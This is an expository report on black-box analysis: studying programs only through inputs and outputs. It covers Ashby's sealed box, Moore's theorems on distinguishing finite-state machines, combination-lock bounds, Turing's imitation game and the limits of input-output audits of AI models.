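# Black-box analysis of machine behaviour: studying and judging programs by their inputs and outputs

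## What it means to study a program from the outside

Black-box analysis is the study of a system through its inputs and outputs, without examining the mechanism in between. The system can be an electrical circuit, an animal or a government office, but in this report it is a program. Engineers and psychologists had long worked this way before the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the American mathematician Edward F. Moore developed a theory of the practice in the 1950s. Much of what outsiders now know about artificial intelligence comes from black-box analysis. Companies that build the most capable AI models increasingly ask outside evaluators to test them for dangerous abilities before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators can often only send the model inputs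 and read its outputs.

### The basic terms

An input is anything that someone outside the program can feed to it, such as a keystroke, a number or a paragraph of English. An output is anything the program returns that this person can observe. A query is one input together with its output. The tester is the person or program that chooses the inputs and draws conclusions from the outputs. A black box is a system that the tester studies only through queries. SEBoK's *Black-Box System (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, still uses the definition from Ashby's 1956 textbook.

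White-box access is permission to read a program's internals, which for an ordinary program means its code. Most current AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) take white-box access to such a model to mean being able to see the weights and the signals that pass through the network as it runs, and to train the model further. Partial access is called grey-box access, though usage varies. Casper and colleagues use the term for access to some internal signals or to the probabilities behind each output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead applies it to a company that runs somebody else's model and has its logs and standing instructions, but not its weights. The boundary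 between grey-box and black-box access is also slightly unclear, since Charnock and colleagues still call access black-box when evaluators can read the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

Many programs return different outputs for the same input at different times. The result of pressing "equals" on a calculator, for example, depends on the keys pressed before it. A program's state is whatever it retains from earlier inputs, and each new input may change the state as well as produce an output. A finite-state machine has a limited number of possible states, and its next state depends only on its present state and the input.

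A specification is a statement of what a program should return for each input. It describes what people want the program to do, which may differ from what the program actually does.

In fixed testing, testers write the whole list of inputs beforehand, while in adaptive testing they can choose each input based on the outputs so far. Suppose a box holds a secret whole number from 1 to 1,000 and returns "yes" whenever the input is at least as large as the secret. An adaptive tester can start at 500, halve the remaining range each time, and find the number within ten queries. A fixed list that works for every possible secret needs 999 inputs, because each pair of neighbouring numbers needs its own input to tell them apart. Only the input 612, for example, separates a secret of 612 from a secret of 613. *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, by the computer scientist Yannakakis, gives a more general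 case, in which the tester has the full diagram of a machine and wants to know which state it started in. For some machines, no such test exists. Where an adaptive test does exist, there is one whose length grows no faster than the square of the number of states, while a fixed test can require exponential length.

### Two programs that no query can separate

Suppose two programmers each write a program that reads a stream of 0s and 1s and, after each symbol, returns "odd" or "even" according to how many 1s have arrived so far. The first program stores a single bit, which starts at 0 and flips whenever a 1 arrives, and returns "odd" when the bit is 1. The second keeps a full count of the 1s and returns "odd" when the count is not divisible by two.

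| Input | Bit program stores | Counting program stores | Both return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | nothing yet |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | odd |

The two programs would agree however long the table ran. The bit *b* and the count *c* both start at 0, so *b* equals the remainder when *c* is divided by 2. An input of 0 changes neither. An input of 1 flips *b* and raises *c* by one, which flips the remainder too. The equality therefore holds after any sequence of inputs, and the outputs depend only on this shared value. Two such programs are indistinguishable, meaning they give the same outputs under every possible experiment, fixed or adaptive.

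Internally, the bit program has two states, while the counting program has one for each whole number. Reading the counting program's memory might reveal that it had received a 1 exactly 4,212 times, while reading the bit would reveal only that the number was even. A tester who starts testing either program mid-run can find out with a single 0 whether the number of 1s so far is odd, but no sequence of inputs will reveal the number itself.

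The example adapts one from Block's *What is Functionalism?* (1996), which uses a two-state parity detector to explain the idea that a state may consist entirely in its relations to inputs, outputs and other states, so that gears or electronics could realise the same table. Block also shows why the definition has to include "every possible experiment". Agreement on the inputs somebody happened to try is much weaker than agreement on all the inputs they could have tried. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, and labels the heat it gives off the first time "odd" and the second time "even". The labelled outputs match a parity detector's for those two inputs, but the bucket has not detected parity, because nothing about it guarantees the right response had the input been a 0.

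In *Deterministic Automata*, Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) define inner and outer likeness exactly. One machine strongly simulates another if the other's states can be translated into its own so that both the outputs and the steps from state to state agree. The bit program strongly simulates the counting program, because every step matches when each count is translated into its remainder. The counting program does not strongly simulate the bit program, because two 1s return the bit to its original value but raise the count by two. Their weaker notion, behavioural simulation, requires only that the outputs agree for every input sequence, and it holds in both directions (translate bit 0 into count 0 and bit 1 into count 1). For any finite machine, Calude and colleagues also construct the smallest machine with the same behaviour, by merging all the states that give the same outputs for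 every input sequence. Applied to the counting program, the same merging combines all the even counts into one state and all the odd counts into another, which gives the bit program.

All of this depends on what counts as an output. A tester who can also time the replies or measure the program's memory use will eventually detect an ever-growing count. On a real computer, the count also has limited storage. Suppose it has eight bits, enough for numbers up to 255. If it rolls over to 0 at the next 1, the program's answers stay correct, because 256 is even. If the programmer makes it stick at 255 instead, the program returns "odd" at the 256th 1 and at every input after that. A tester can then distinguish it from the other two programs, but only by sending more than 255 1s in a run.

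### Three aims

Yannakakis describes testing as a game. The tester starts with some information about what might be in the box, tries to establish some fact about it, and wins if the verdict is right. The *Automata, experiments with* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists five such aims, including diagnosing a particular fault. Three aims recur throughout the subject: identifying which machine is in the box, predicting its output for an untried input, and judging whether it meets a standard.

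Prediction does not require identification. A tester who knows that the box holds either the bit program or the counting program, fresh from the start, can predict every reply it will ever give and has no way at all to say which of the two it is. Nor does identification always bring prediction with it. Somebody who knows for certain that the box contains the bit program, but meets it halfway through a run, cannot predict the reply to the next input, because that depends on the state as well as the program. (One query cures this particular ignorance. In larger machines the cure may be long, or may not exist.)

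The difference between predicting a program's outputs and identifying how it works has mattered in court. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, and its formula is a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores. That model relied on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of relying on race too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that this conclusion does not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race could reproduce most of the scores of a program that does not. A good imitation therefore cannot settle whether COMPAS uses race, much as a perfect record of parity answers cannot show whether a program keeps a counter.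 Rudin does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race.

Judgement is different again, because it needs a standard from outside the box. If the specification only requires a program to return the parity of the 1s so far, the bit program and the counting program both meet it, and a buyer who cares about nothing else doesn't need to know which one is inside. If the standard is instead a privacy rule against retaining how many 1s have arrived, only the bit program passes. A tester who can predict every output still can't apply that rule, because it concerns what the program stores.

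A tester can also fail a program long before being able to predict much of its behaviour. The machine in Block's own table, for example, alternates correctly between "odd" and "even" when fed only 1s, but returns the wrong word every time it is fed a 0. Block notes the error only for a 0 that comes before any 1, but it also occurs after a 1. Given 1 and then 0, the machine returns "odd" and then "even", although it has received only one 1. Although a thousand 1s would reveal nothing wrong, a tester who starts with a 0 can fail the machine after one query, while knowing almost nothing about how it would respond to other inputs.

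It is harder to show that a program is correct than to show that it is faulty. The sticking counter, for example, replies correctly to the first 255 1s and wrongly to the next. Theorists of testing therefore tend to assume that the tester already knows something about the program, commonly an upper limit on its number of states. Without such a limit, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, no algorithm can identify every finite-state machine from its behaviour.

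### Why anyone works from outside

Testers often have to study a program from the outside because its owner keeps the internals secret. Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that some leading AI developers had kept most details of their models private, and that voluntary outside audits of those models had mainly examined inputs and outputs. Developers have reasons to limit access. An outsider with deep access might leak a valuable design or help someone steal the weights, and Charnock and colleagues add that providing access takes staff time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to see far more than they do now, but in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) they accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential.

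In other cases the internals are out of reach. The source code of an old program may have been lost. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator or response team that arrives after an AI system has caused an incident. Such an investigator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn anything beyond the system's visible behaviour.

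Sometimes a program's internals are visible but do not help explain its behaviour. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that nothing literally prevents anyone from looking inside most computing systems. A person who knows every weight in a neural network may still be almost unable to say how it turns a given input into a given output, because the weights interact and their combined effect is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

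Some testers also choose to work from the outside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least black-box access, partly because the method works whatever the mechanism is and partly because programs, unlike a firm's human recruiters, are easy to question repeatedly. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong, because it assumes that the version tested is the version in use and that the system treats a tester's inputs like anyone else's. Casper and colleagues point out that an AI model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction of them, so the findings depend on which inputs the tester chooses. A separate literature covers what access to the code can add to such findings.

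The mixture of motives has left "black box" with two meanings. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models that are proprietary. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) combines both in one definition, and much writing on AI shifts between them. Secrecy excludes only the people without access, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes, whereas complexity excludes everyone, including the makers. COMPAS is secret, but its task does not seem to require a formula beyond human understanding, since Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past offences predict rearrest equally well.

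In this report, a system is a black box when someone studies it only through its inputs and outputs, for whatever reason. The term describes how the tester works, so it does not exactly match either of the meanings above. A ten-line program on a locked server qualifies, and so does a neural network whose weights anyone can download, as long as the tester only queries it. Once the tester opens the file of weights, the network is no longer a black box in this sense, even if the numbers mean little to the tester.

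## The first theory of experiments on closed machines, 1948 to 1956

In September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture in Pasadena, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, in which he used black boxes to make the brain easier to study. He proposed that physiologists find out how a single nerve cell works, while mathematicians treat each cell as a black box, assume that it gives definite responses to definite stimuli, and study how such cells combine into larger systems. He estimated that the human central nervous system has about 10 billion nerve cells. By a comparable count, the computers of the day had a few thousand or tens of thousands of parts.

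Von Neumann acknowledged the method's limits. It starts from assumed responses, so it is a poor way to find out whether real cells respond like that. Even simple electrical devices fit the description only roughly. One of his examples is a device that takes in two currents and returns a third equal to their product, but he pointed out that any real device of this sort returns the product plus a small unknown error.

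### Ashby's sealed box

Von Neumann assumed that he knew how each box behaved and asked what a collection of them could do. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, started with a single box whose behaviour nobody knew. An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals. He applies whatever voltages or shocks he likes to the inputs, observes what he can at the outputs, and has to deduce what he can about the contents.

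Ashby says the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Telephone engineers had a milder version, because they had to test equipment in the middle of working machinery that they could not dismantle without good reason. Ashby thought the same methods applied to a clinician testing a patient with brain damage and to a child learning which way to turn a door handle.

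The experimenter's data are always a dated list of what went in and what came out, which Ashby calls a protocol. In his worked example the box has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The experimenter records 17 moments in a row, beginning with α and g, then α and j, then α and f. Sorting the 16 steps between them by input and output gives this table of what came next:

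| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

In the record, for example, α occurs with h three times, and j follows each time. No cell contains two different results, so the experimenter can report that the box behaved like a deterministic machine throughout the record. The cell for β with g is empty because the two never occurred together.

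Ashby concludes that everything an experimenter can learn from a box comes from rearranging the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". This is right if the experimenter assumes nothing about the box. Ashby says such an experimenter may as well choose inputs by throwing dice, having no facts yet to justify another method. Someone who has studied similar boxes before can do better, and much of the later theory concerns how much a tester gains from knowing a little in advance.

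When a cell contains two different results, Ashby says the experimenter can either settle for statistical regularities or look for something else to measure. A chemist whose reaction seems erratic, for instance, may find that it becomes predictable once he takes traces of chloride into account.

### Memory as something the observer infers

In that example the experimenter could see everything that mattered. Ashby then considers an observer who can see only part of the machine. He describes a calculator that will shortly print a 1 or a 2, depending on how one point on a magnetic tape is magnetised. The magnetisation depends in turn on whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape can predict the result from the machine's present condition alone, but one who cannot see it has to ask about the switch, and will insist that the machine has a memory.

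According to Ashby, the two observers do not really disagree, because one is describing a system that includes the tape and the other a system without it. When a deterministic system looks unpredictable because part of it is hidden, an observer may still be able to predict its behaviour by taking earlier events into account. Ashby infers that memory is partly a relation between a system and an observer. In his more everyday example, a friend's dog cringes in a corner whenever a car passes. The behaviour seems to have no cause until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago.

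The tape is magnetised one way or the other whoever is watching, but whether an explanation has to refer to the past depends on the observer. Likewise, anyone who can read the parity program's stored bit does not need to know the earlier inputs.

Ashby's remedy also requires a record of the past. The visitor could understand the dog's behaviour only because the friend remembered the accident. A tester who is given a machine that has already been running, with no record of its history, has to work out its hidden state by experiment.

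### Turing's thousand units of storage

Six years before Ashby's book, Alan Turing argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that experiments on a closed machine could fail completely in practice. The paper is best known for the imitation game, a test of machine intelligence by conversation. It also describes discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. Turing's example is a wheel with three positions that clicks round once a second unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights in only one of the positions. A table gives the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting. Anyone who has the table and knows the current position can predict what the lamp will do for any sequence of lever settings.

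Turing then answered the objection that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He argued that failing to find laws of behaviour is weak evidence that none exist. If observation could always uncover such laws, anyone watching a discrete-state machine should be able to learn to predict it "within a reasonable time, say a thousand years". He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and, given one sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs alone to predict the result for any number they had not tried.

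The arithmetic supports him. There are 10 million billion sixteen-figure numbers, counting those that begin with zeros. At two seconds each, a thousand years of questions would cover about 16 billion of them, or roughly one in 630,000. A list of past replies would therefore almost never contain the one the tester wanted to predict, so the tester would have to find the rule.

The replies might well contain enough information to identify the program. If a unit of storage is a binary digit, there are 2^1000 ways to fill the program's storage, and a single sixteen-figure reply can distinguish up to 10^16 possibilities. Nineteen well-spread replies could in principle leave only one candidate. Finding it is difficult because 2^1000 has 302 digits, and nobody could check the candidates one by one. Turing did not prove that no shortcut exists, so his claim remained a challenge. But it illustrates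 how a program could be small, deterministic and freely available for questioning, and still leave a tester with no practical way to predict its next answer.

Turing also noted that observers cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, because a machine that makes its choices from the digits of π looks much the same as one that chooses at random.

### Moore's two kinds of experiment

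Moore turned these scattered observations into theorems in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", his chapter in the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*. The title uses the physicists' term for thought experiments. The chapter deals with finite-state machines that have no random element and whose output depends only on their present state. Turing's wheel, with its lamp, is such a machine, and so is the parity program if it shows "even" before the first input arrives.

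In a simple experiment, the tester has one copy of the machine, feeds it a sequence of inputs and reads the outputs. The sequence may be fixed in advance or adapted to the outputs along the way. In a multiple experiment, the tester has several copies, all starting in the same state, and can give each a different sequence. A single machine that can be reset to its starting state works just as well.

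Moore's leading example is a secret device captured from an enemy in wartime. The tester has to find out what it does, and may already have some idea, for instance that it is a fuse or a cipher machine. It may be unsafe to open because of a booby trap. It may also explode during the test, which Moore's theory treats as one more state that some sequence of inputs can reach and no input can leave. The tester can then learn nothing further from that copy.

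He also mentions a psychiatrist, who questions a patient and listens to the answers to find out what is wrong. An experimenter who may not open the machine is roughly in the position of a psychiatrist rather than a brain surgeon. A psychiatrist can run only simple experiments, since nobody can supply a second copy of the patient in the same condition.

### A starting state that no single experiment can recover

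Moore's first theorem shows how much difference a second copy can make. His machine A has four states and two inputs, 0 and 1:

| State | Output shown | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | q4 | q3 |
| q2 | 0 | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | q2 | q2 |

Suppose the tester has this table and wants to know which state the machine started in. For any two states, there is an experiment that tells them apart. State q4 differs from the others because it shows a 1 immediately. An input of 0 separates q1 from q2, because q1 moves to q4 and shows a 1, while q2 moves to q1 and shows a 0. The same input separates q2 from q3, and an input of 1 separates q1 from q3.

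Yet no simple experiment can tell all four starting states apart. If the machine shows a 0 at the start, the tester can send either 0 or 1. Sending 0 takes both q1 and q3 to q4, after which no later input can show which of the two was the starting state. Sending 1 takes both q1 and q2 to q3, with the same result. Either choice removes a distinction that the other input would have revealed.

Having two copies of the machine solves this problem, because the tester can send 0 to one and 1 to the other. Among the states whose first output is 0, q1 then gives 1 and 0, q2 gives 0 and 0, and q3 gives 1 and 1.

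Moore compared his result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a physicist can measure an electron's position or its velocity precisely but not both. According to Calude and colleagues, later studies developed the comparison and mainly concluded that an automaton's initial state can't be determined. This is too broad, because a tester can work out the starting state of many machines. A tester who releases the lever on Turing's wheel, for example, can tell where it started by whether the lamp is lit at once, after one click or after two. The comparison with physics is also loose, because a second copy of machine A removes the limit, whereas preparing a second electron in the same way doesn't remove Heisenberg's.

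### Why no experiment can rule out a larger machine

The tester of machine A had its full table but did not know its starting state. Moore's second theorem concerns a tester who does not have the table. It states that for any machine and any multiple experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from the original. The proof constructs such a machine.

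1. Call the original machine S and suppose that it has *n* states. Let *k* be the number of steps in the longest run of the experiment, counting one step for each output the tester reads, including the output on show before the first input.
2. Write out the list of S's states *k* + 1 times, and call each list a layer. The new machine, T, has all of these as its states, so it has *n*(*k* + 1) of them.
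3. Wherever S moves from one state to another on some input, let T make the same move on the same input, but also drop down one layer. In the last layer, let T stay where it is whatever the input.
4. In layers 1 to *k*, give every state the output it has in S. In layer *k* + 1, give every state a different output.
5. Start T in layer 1, in the state where S starts. Each input moves both machines to corresponding states and takes T one layer down. The first *k* outputs therefore agree, and the next one does not.

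Every copy of T would pass through the whole experiment exactly as S did, because no run lasts longer than *k* steps. One more step would expose the difference. (A tester who does not know where S started might put this late difference down to another starting state of S. To exclude that, *k* has to be at least *n* − 1, for a reason given below. Making *k* larger than the experiment requires does no harm.)

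Suppose a tester has read 1,000 correct answers from the two-state parity program. A machine with 2,002 states can give the same 1,000 answers and then start reporting odd numbers as even. The counter described earlier, which sticks at 255, is a simpler example of the same problem because it is correct until its 256th 1.

It follows that no experiment on what Moore calls "a completely unknown machine" can identify it among all sequential machines. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012), an article mainly about quantum physics, restates the result to say that observation can set a lower bound on the number of states a system has, but never an upper bound.

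A box that outputs 0, 0, 0 and then 1 while the tester repeats the same input must have at least four states. If it had been in the same state at two of those moments, the same outputs would have followed both times, but the 1 came three steps after the first moment, two after the second, one after the third and at the fourth itself. No comparable argument gives an upper limit on the number of states, because a longer record might always have revealed another one.

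Fields adds that people can still build and use a model of a system but, given the theorem, they have no grounds for calling it complete. The same holds when the hidden difference is outside the machine. In one of Fields's examples, an observer with only a Geiger counter reads 3 counts a second both one metre from a cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source that is four times as active, and so cannot tell which source is in the room.

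### What a limit on size makes possible

Moore avoided this problem by assuming the tester knows in advance that the machine has at most *n* states. This rules out a machine with *n*(*k* + 1) states, so experiments can reach definite conclusions. Moore calculated how many steps they need. The table assumes that any two states of the same machine can be told apart by some experiment. The tester has the full diagram of the machines in every row but the last, and the final column assumes four states, two inputs and two outputs.

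| What the tester wants to find out | Steps that always suffice | With *n* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| In which of two given states a machine started | *n* − 1 | 3 |
| Which of two distinguishable machines is in the box, given the state in which each would have started | 2*n* − 1 | 7 |
| In which state a machine is at the end of the experiment | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 6 |
| Which machine with at most *n* states is in the box | *n*^(*nm*+2) · *p*^*n* / *n*! | about 699,000 |

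The figure of *n* − 1 comes from sorting the states into groups. States that show the same output start in the same group. There are at least two groups, because if every state showed the same output, no experiment could tell them apart. Each round then splits any group in which some input sends two members to different groups, which corresponds to running the experiment one step longer. If a round splits nothing, no later round will either, so every round must add at least one group until each state is alone. Since there are at least two groups after one output, there are *n* groups after at most *n* − 1 outputs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that this figure can't be lowered, because some machines need all *n* − 1 steps.

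To compare two machines with *n* states each, Moore treats them as a single machine with 2*n* states, made up of two unconnected halves. Telling the machines apart then means telling apart two states of the combined machine, and the same argument gives a bound of 2*n* − 1.

Finding a machine's final state is easier than finding its starting state, as Machine A shows. Suppose it begins by showing a 0, so it is in q1, q2 or q3. The tester sends a 0. If the machine now shows a 1, it must be in q4, and if it shows a 0, it must be in q1. After one input, the tester knows the machine's present state and can predict every future output, though in the first case the tester will never know whether it started in q1 or q3.

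In the general case, suppose the tester has narrowed the present state down to *r* candidates. By the sorting argument, some experiment of at most *n* − *r* + 1 steps separates at least two of them, so any outcome rules out at least one candidate. In the worst case, each experiment rules out only one, and the total number of steps is 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1), which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Moore's open problems included how to improve this figure and how to check a machine against its design. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student at Moscow State University, lowered the figure to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 + 1 for adaptive experiments in *Solution to a problem in the theory of finite automatons* (1960). This saves *n* − 2 steps, so the figure for four states falls from 6 to 4. One way to obtain the saving is to use the last output of each stage as the first output of the next, so that the tester need not observe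 it twice. Karatsuba also proved that some machines require the full number of steps, so the figure cannot be lowered further.

These experiments soon had practical uses. Panteleev, introducing a talk on the subject, mentions testing electronic circuits and communication protocols. In both cases the engineers usually have a diagram of the machine they meant to build.

### Identification and the combination lock

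The last row of the table covers a tester who does not have the diagram. Moore assumes that any two states of the machine can be distinguished and that every state can be reached from every other. Without the second condition, a wrong input might put the machine in something like the exploded state and end the investigation early.

Most of the formula is a count of candidate machines. A machine with *n* states and *m* inputs has *nm* entries in its table of moves, with *n* choices for each, and each state has one of *p* outputs, so there are *n*^(*nm*) · *p*^*n* possible tables. Dividing by *n*! accounts for tables that differ only in the names of their states. The bound then allows *n*² steps for each candidate. With four states, two inputs and two outputs, there are roughly 43,700 candidates at 16 steps each, which gives the total of about 699,000 steps. At one step per second, the experiment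 would take eight days. A fifth state raises the total to about 65 million steps, or two years.

If the tester could see the states directly, as on Ashby's complete set of dials, they would have only eight entries to fill in for the four-state machine. Most of the effort goes into inferring the states from outputs that several of them share.

Moore's formula only says how many steps are enough, and a cleverer method might need far fewer. He used the example of a combination lock to show that no method can avoid exponential growth. Consider a lock with the digits 0 to 9 and the combination 3-1-9. It needs four states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far:

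| State | Display | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No correct digits | closed | 3 leads to one correct digit; anything else changes nothing |
| One correct digit | closed | 1 leads to two correct digits; 3 changes nothing; anything else leads back to none |
| Two correct digits | closed | 9 opens the lock; 3 leads back to one correct digit; anything else leads back to none |
| Open | open | 3 leads to one correct digit; anything else leads back to none |

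If someone enters 3, 1, 4, the lock advances twice and then returns to the beginning, but the display reads "closed" throughout. If the person then enters 3, 3, 1, 9, the lock opens on the last digit. Until then, a lock set to 5-5-5 or 8-0-2 would have produced the same outputs.

A tester who knows everything about the lock's design except its three-digit combination has 1,000 possible locks to distinguish. Each new digit tests at most one new combination, because it completes only one string of three. To be certain, the tester may have to eliminate 999 combinations, which takes at least 1,001 digits. A well-chosen sequence comes close to this minimum, since a string of 1,002 digits can contain every combination exactly once. Choosing each digit in response to the display does not help, because the display reads "closed" after every wrong attempt.

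A lock with *n* states and *m* possible digits has a combination of length *n* − 1. There are *m*^(*n*−1) such combinations, and the experiment needs at least about that many inputs. With ten possible digits, each added state makes the experiment about ten times longer. If the lock has nine states and so an eight-digit combination, a tester entering one digit per second would need more than three years in the worst case.

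The result depends heavily on what the lock displays. If a faulty display also showed how many digits were correct so far, the tester could find the first digit within ten tries. Each try at the second digit would take at most two entries, because the tester might have to re-enter the first digit after a mistake, and each try at the third would take at most three. The tester would need at most sixty entries in total, instead of about a thousand.

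For a machine with four states and two inputs, Moore's lock example shows that some experiments need about eight steps, while his general method may take 699,000.

### Typical machines are much easier

These figures are for the worst machine of each size, and most machines need far fewer steps. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives results for almost all machines, meaning that the share of exceptions approaches zero as the number of states grows. Suppose a tester has the diagram of a machine with *r* states, *m* inputs and *p* outputs, and knows that it started in one of two particular states. Identifying the starting state takes *r* − 1 steps in the worst case, but at most log_*m* log_*p* *r* + 4 for almost all machines. With a million states, two inputs and two outputs, that is about eight steps instead of 999,999.

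If a machine could have started in any of its million states, bringing it into a known state takes about 500 billion inputs in the worst case, but fewer than 100 for almost all machines of that size. No algorithm can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown, but according to the encyclopedia, a large part of them can still be identified.

Computer scientists reached similar figures by studying the sorting procedure described above, which programmers use to reduce machines to their smallest equivalent form. The number of rounds it needs is the length of the longest input sequence required to separate any two distinguishable states. *Minimization of Automata* (2010), a survey, gives the worst case as *n* − 2 rounds. This agrees with Moore's *n* − 1 steps, because Moore also counts the output before the first input. In *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization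 Algorithm* (2009), Bassino, David and Nicaud proved that the average number of rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of *n* for machines with two outputs in which every state is reachable from the start, if each such machine is equally likely. They also ran the procedure on random machines with two inputs, 20,000 for each size, and found that the number of rounds rose very slowly as the machines grew.

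Their proof applies to each wiring diagram separately, so assigning the two outputs at random makes long experiments unnecessary on average, no matter how the states are connected. The logarithmic bound is the best possible for machines with a single input, but the average is smaller for machines with at least two. *Asymptotic enumeration of Minimal Automata* (2011) shows that the procedure's average running time is of the order of *n* log log *n*. Each round takes time proportional to *n*, so the average number of rounds is of the order of log log *n*, which barely increases over the range of sizes an engineer would meet.

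In a randomly wired machine, two different states quickly lead to different places. After one step, a pair of states leads to one new pair for each possible input. After two steps, the number of new pairs is the square of the number of inputs, and so on. The original two states remain indistinguishable only if the states in every pair give the same output. In a lock, by contrast, nearly every input leads back to the same state, and only one path leads anywhere else.

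Carrasco and Yovine (2026), in *Minimality of Random Moore Automata under Prefix-Dependent Congruences*, extended the analysis to machines with any fixed number of outputs, in which some inputs may be unavailable in some states. They proved that a large random machine almost certainly has no two states that a tester would find indistinguishable, if the outputs vary and every state accepts at least three inputs.

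General bounds can also be much larger than necessary for a particular family of machines that behave randomly. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) studies machines that take no input and emit symbols with certain probabilities. It constructs pairs of different machines, each with 2^*m* states, that give the same probability to every sequence of *m* symbols. Longer sequences distinguish them. The classical general bound requires sequences of up to 2^(*m*+1) − 1 symbols, while a bound that uses the structure of these machines requires only 2*m* + 2. For machines with 1,024 states, these bounds are 2,047 and 22 symbols.

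A tester can rely on the typical figures only if the machine resembles one drawn at random. Locks do not resemble one, because their makers choose the wiring so that most inputs reveal nothing. Ordinary programs can also be untypical unintentionally. The program that counts 1s to report their parity has a vast number of states that no query can tell apart, which almost never happens in a large random machine of the kind Carrasco and Yovine studied. They raise this as a problem for people who use random machines to evaluate algorithms that reconstruct a machine from its behaviour, because such trials hardly ever include duplicated states. Handling those states correctly is often crucial to whether an algorithm gives the right answer or finishes at all.

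## Judging intelligence by answers alone, from 1948 to today

In 1948, eight years before Moore published his theorems, Turing described an experiment in which a judge had to decide whether he was dealing with a machine. It appears at the end of *Intelligent Machinery*, a report that Jack Copeland reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004). No computer of the time could play chess, so Turing used a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand.

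The experiment needs three people. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates the paper machine by following its rules, and is ideally both a mathematician and a chess player so that he can do this fairly fast. C plays against either A or B, who is in another room, and learns only the moves. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell whether he was playing A or the machine. He had tried a less idealized version, but his report does not give the number of games or how often C was right.

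Turing wanted to illustrate a claim about the judge, not to measure how well the rules played, as later chess programmers did with strength ratings. He argued that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that people who can explain and predict its behaviour are hardly tempted to call it intelligent. B looks up every move in the rules and sees a procedure, while C may see a weak player thinking. C's skill presumably matters too, since a strong player might notice mistakes that no human beginner makes.

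### The imitation game

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing replaced chess with conversation. He began with a guessing game. An interrogator sits alone in a room and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help him, probably by telling the truth. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

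Typing prevents the interrogator from using tone of voice as a clue. Turing also wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Written questions could still cover almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34,957 plus 70,764. The answer to the sum, 105,621, comes after about 30 seconds and is 100 too low, whereas an instant, correct answer would have suggested a machine.

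The rules for scoring are less clear. Copeland thinks a machine passes if interrogators misidentify it as often as they misidentify a man pretending to be a woman. Later in Turing's paper, though, the machine's opponent is a man. In a 1952 BBC discussion, which the computer scientist Shieber (2007) quotes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Turing described a jury that sometimes questions a machine and sometimes a man, so that the jury cannot simply answer "machine" every time. The paper's best-known figure is a prediction that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

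### A definition of thinking, or evidence of it

Turing's readers disagree about whether he meant the game as a definition. Block calls it an influential behaviourist definition of intelligence, one on which being intelligent is only a matter of behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French also describe it as a definition. Turing gave this reading some support by proposing to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a question about the game, and by calling the original question too meaningless to deserve discussion.

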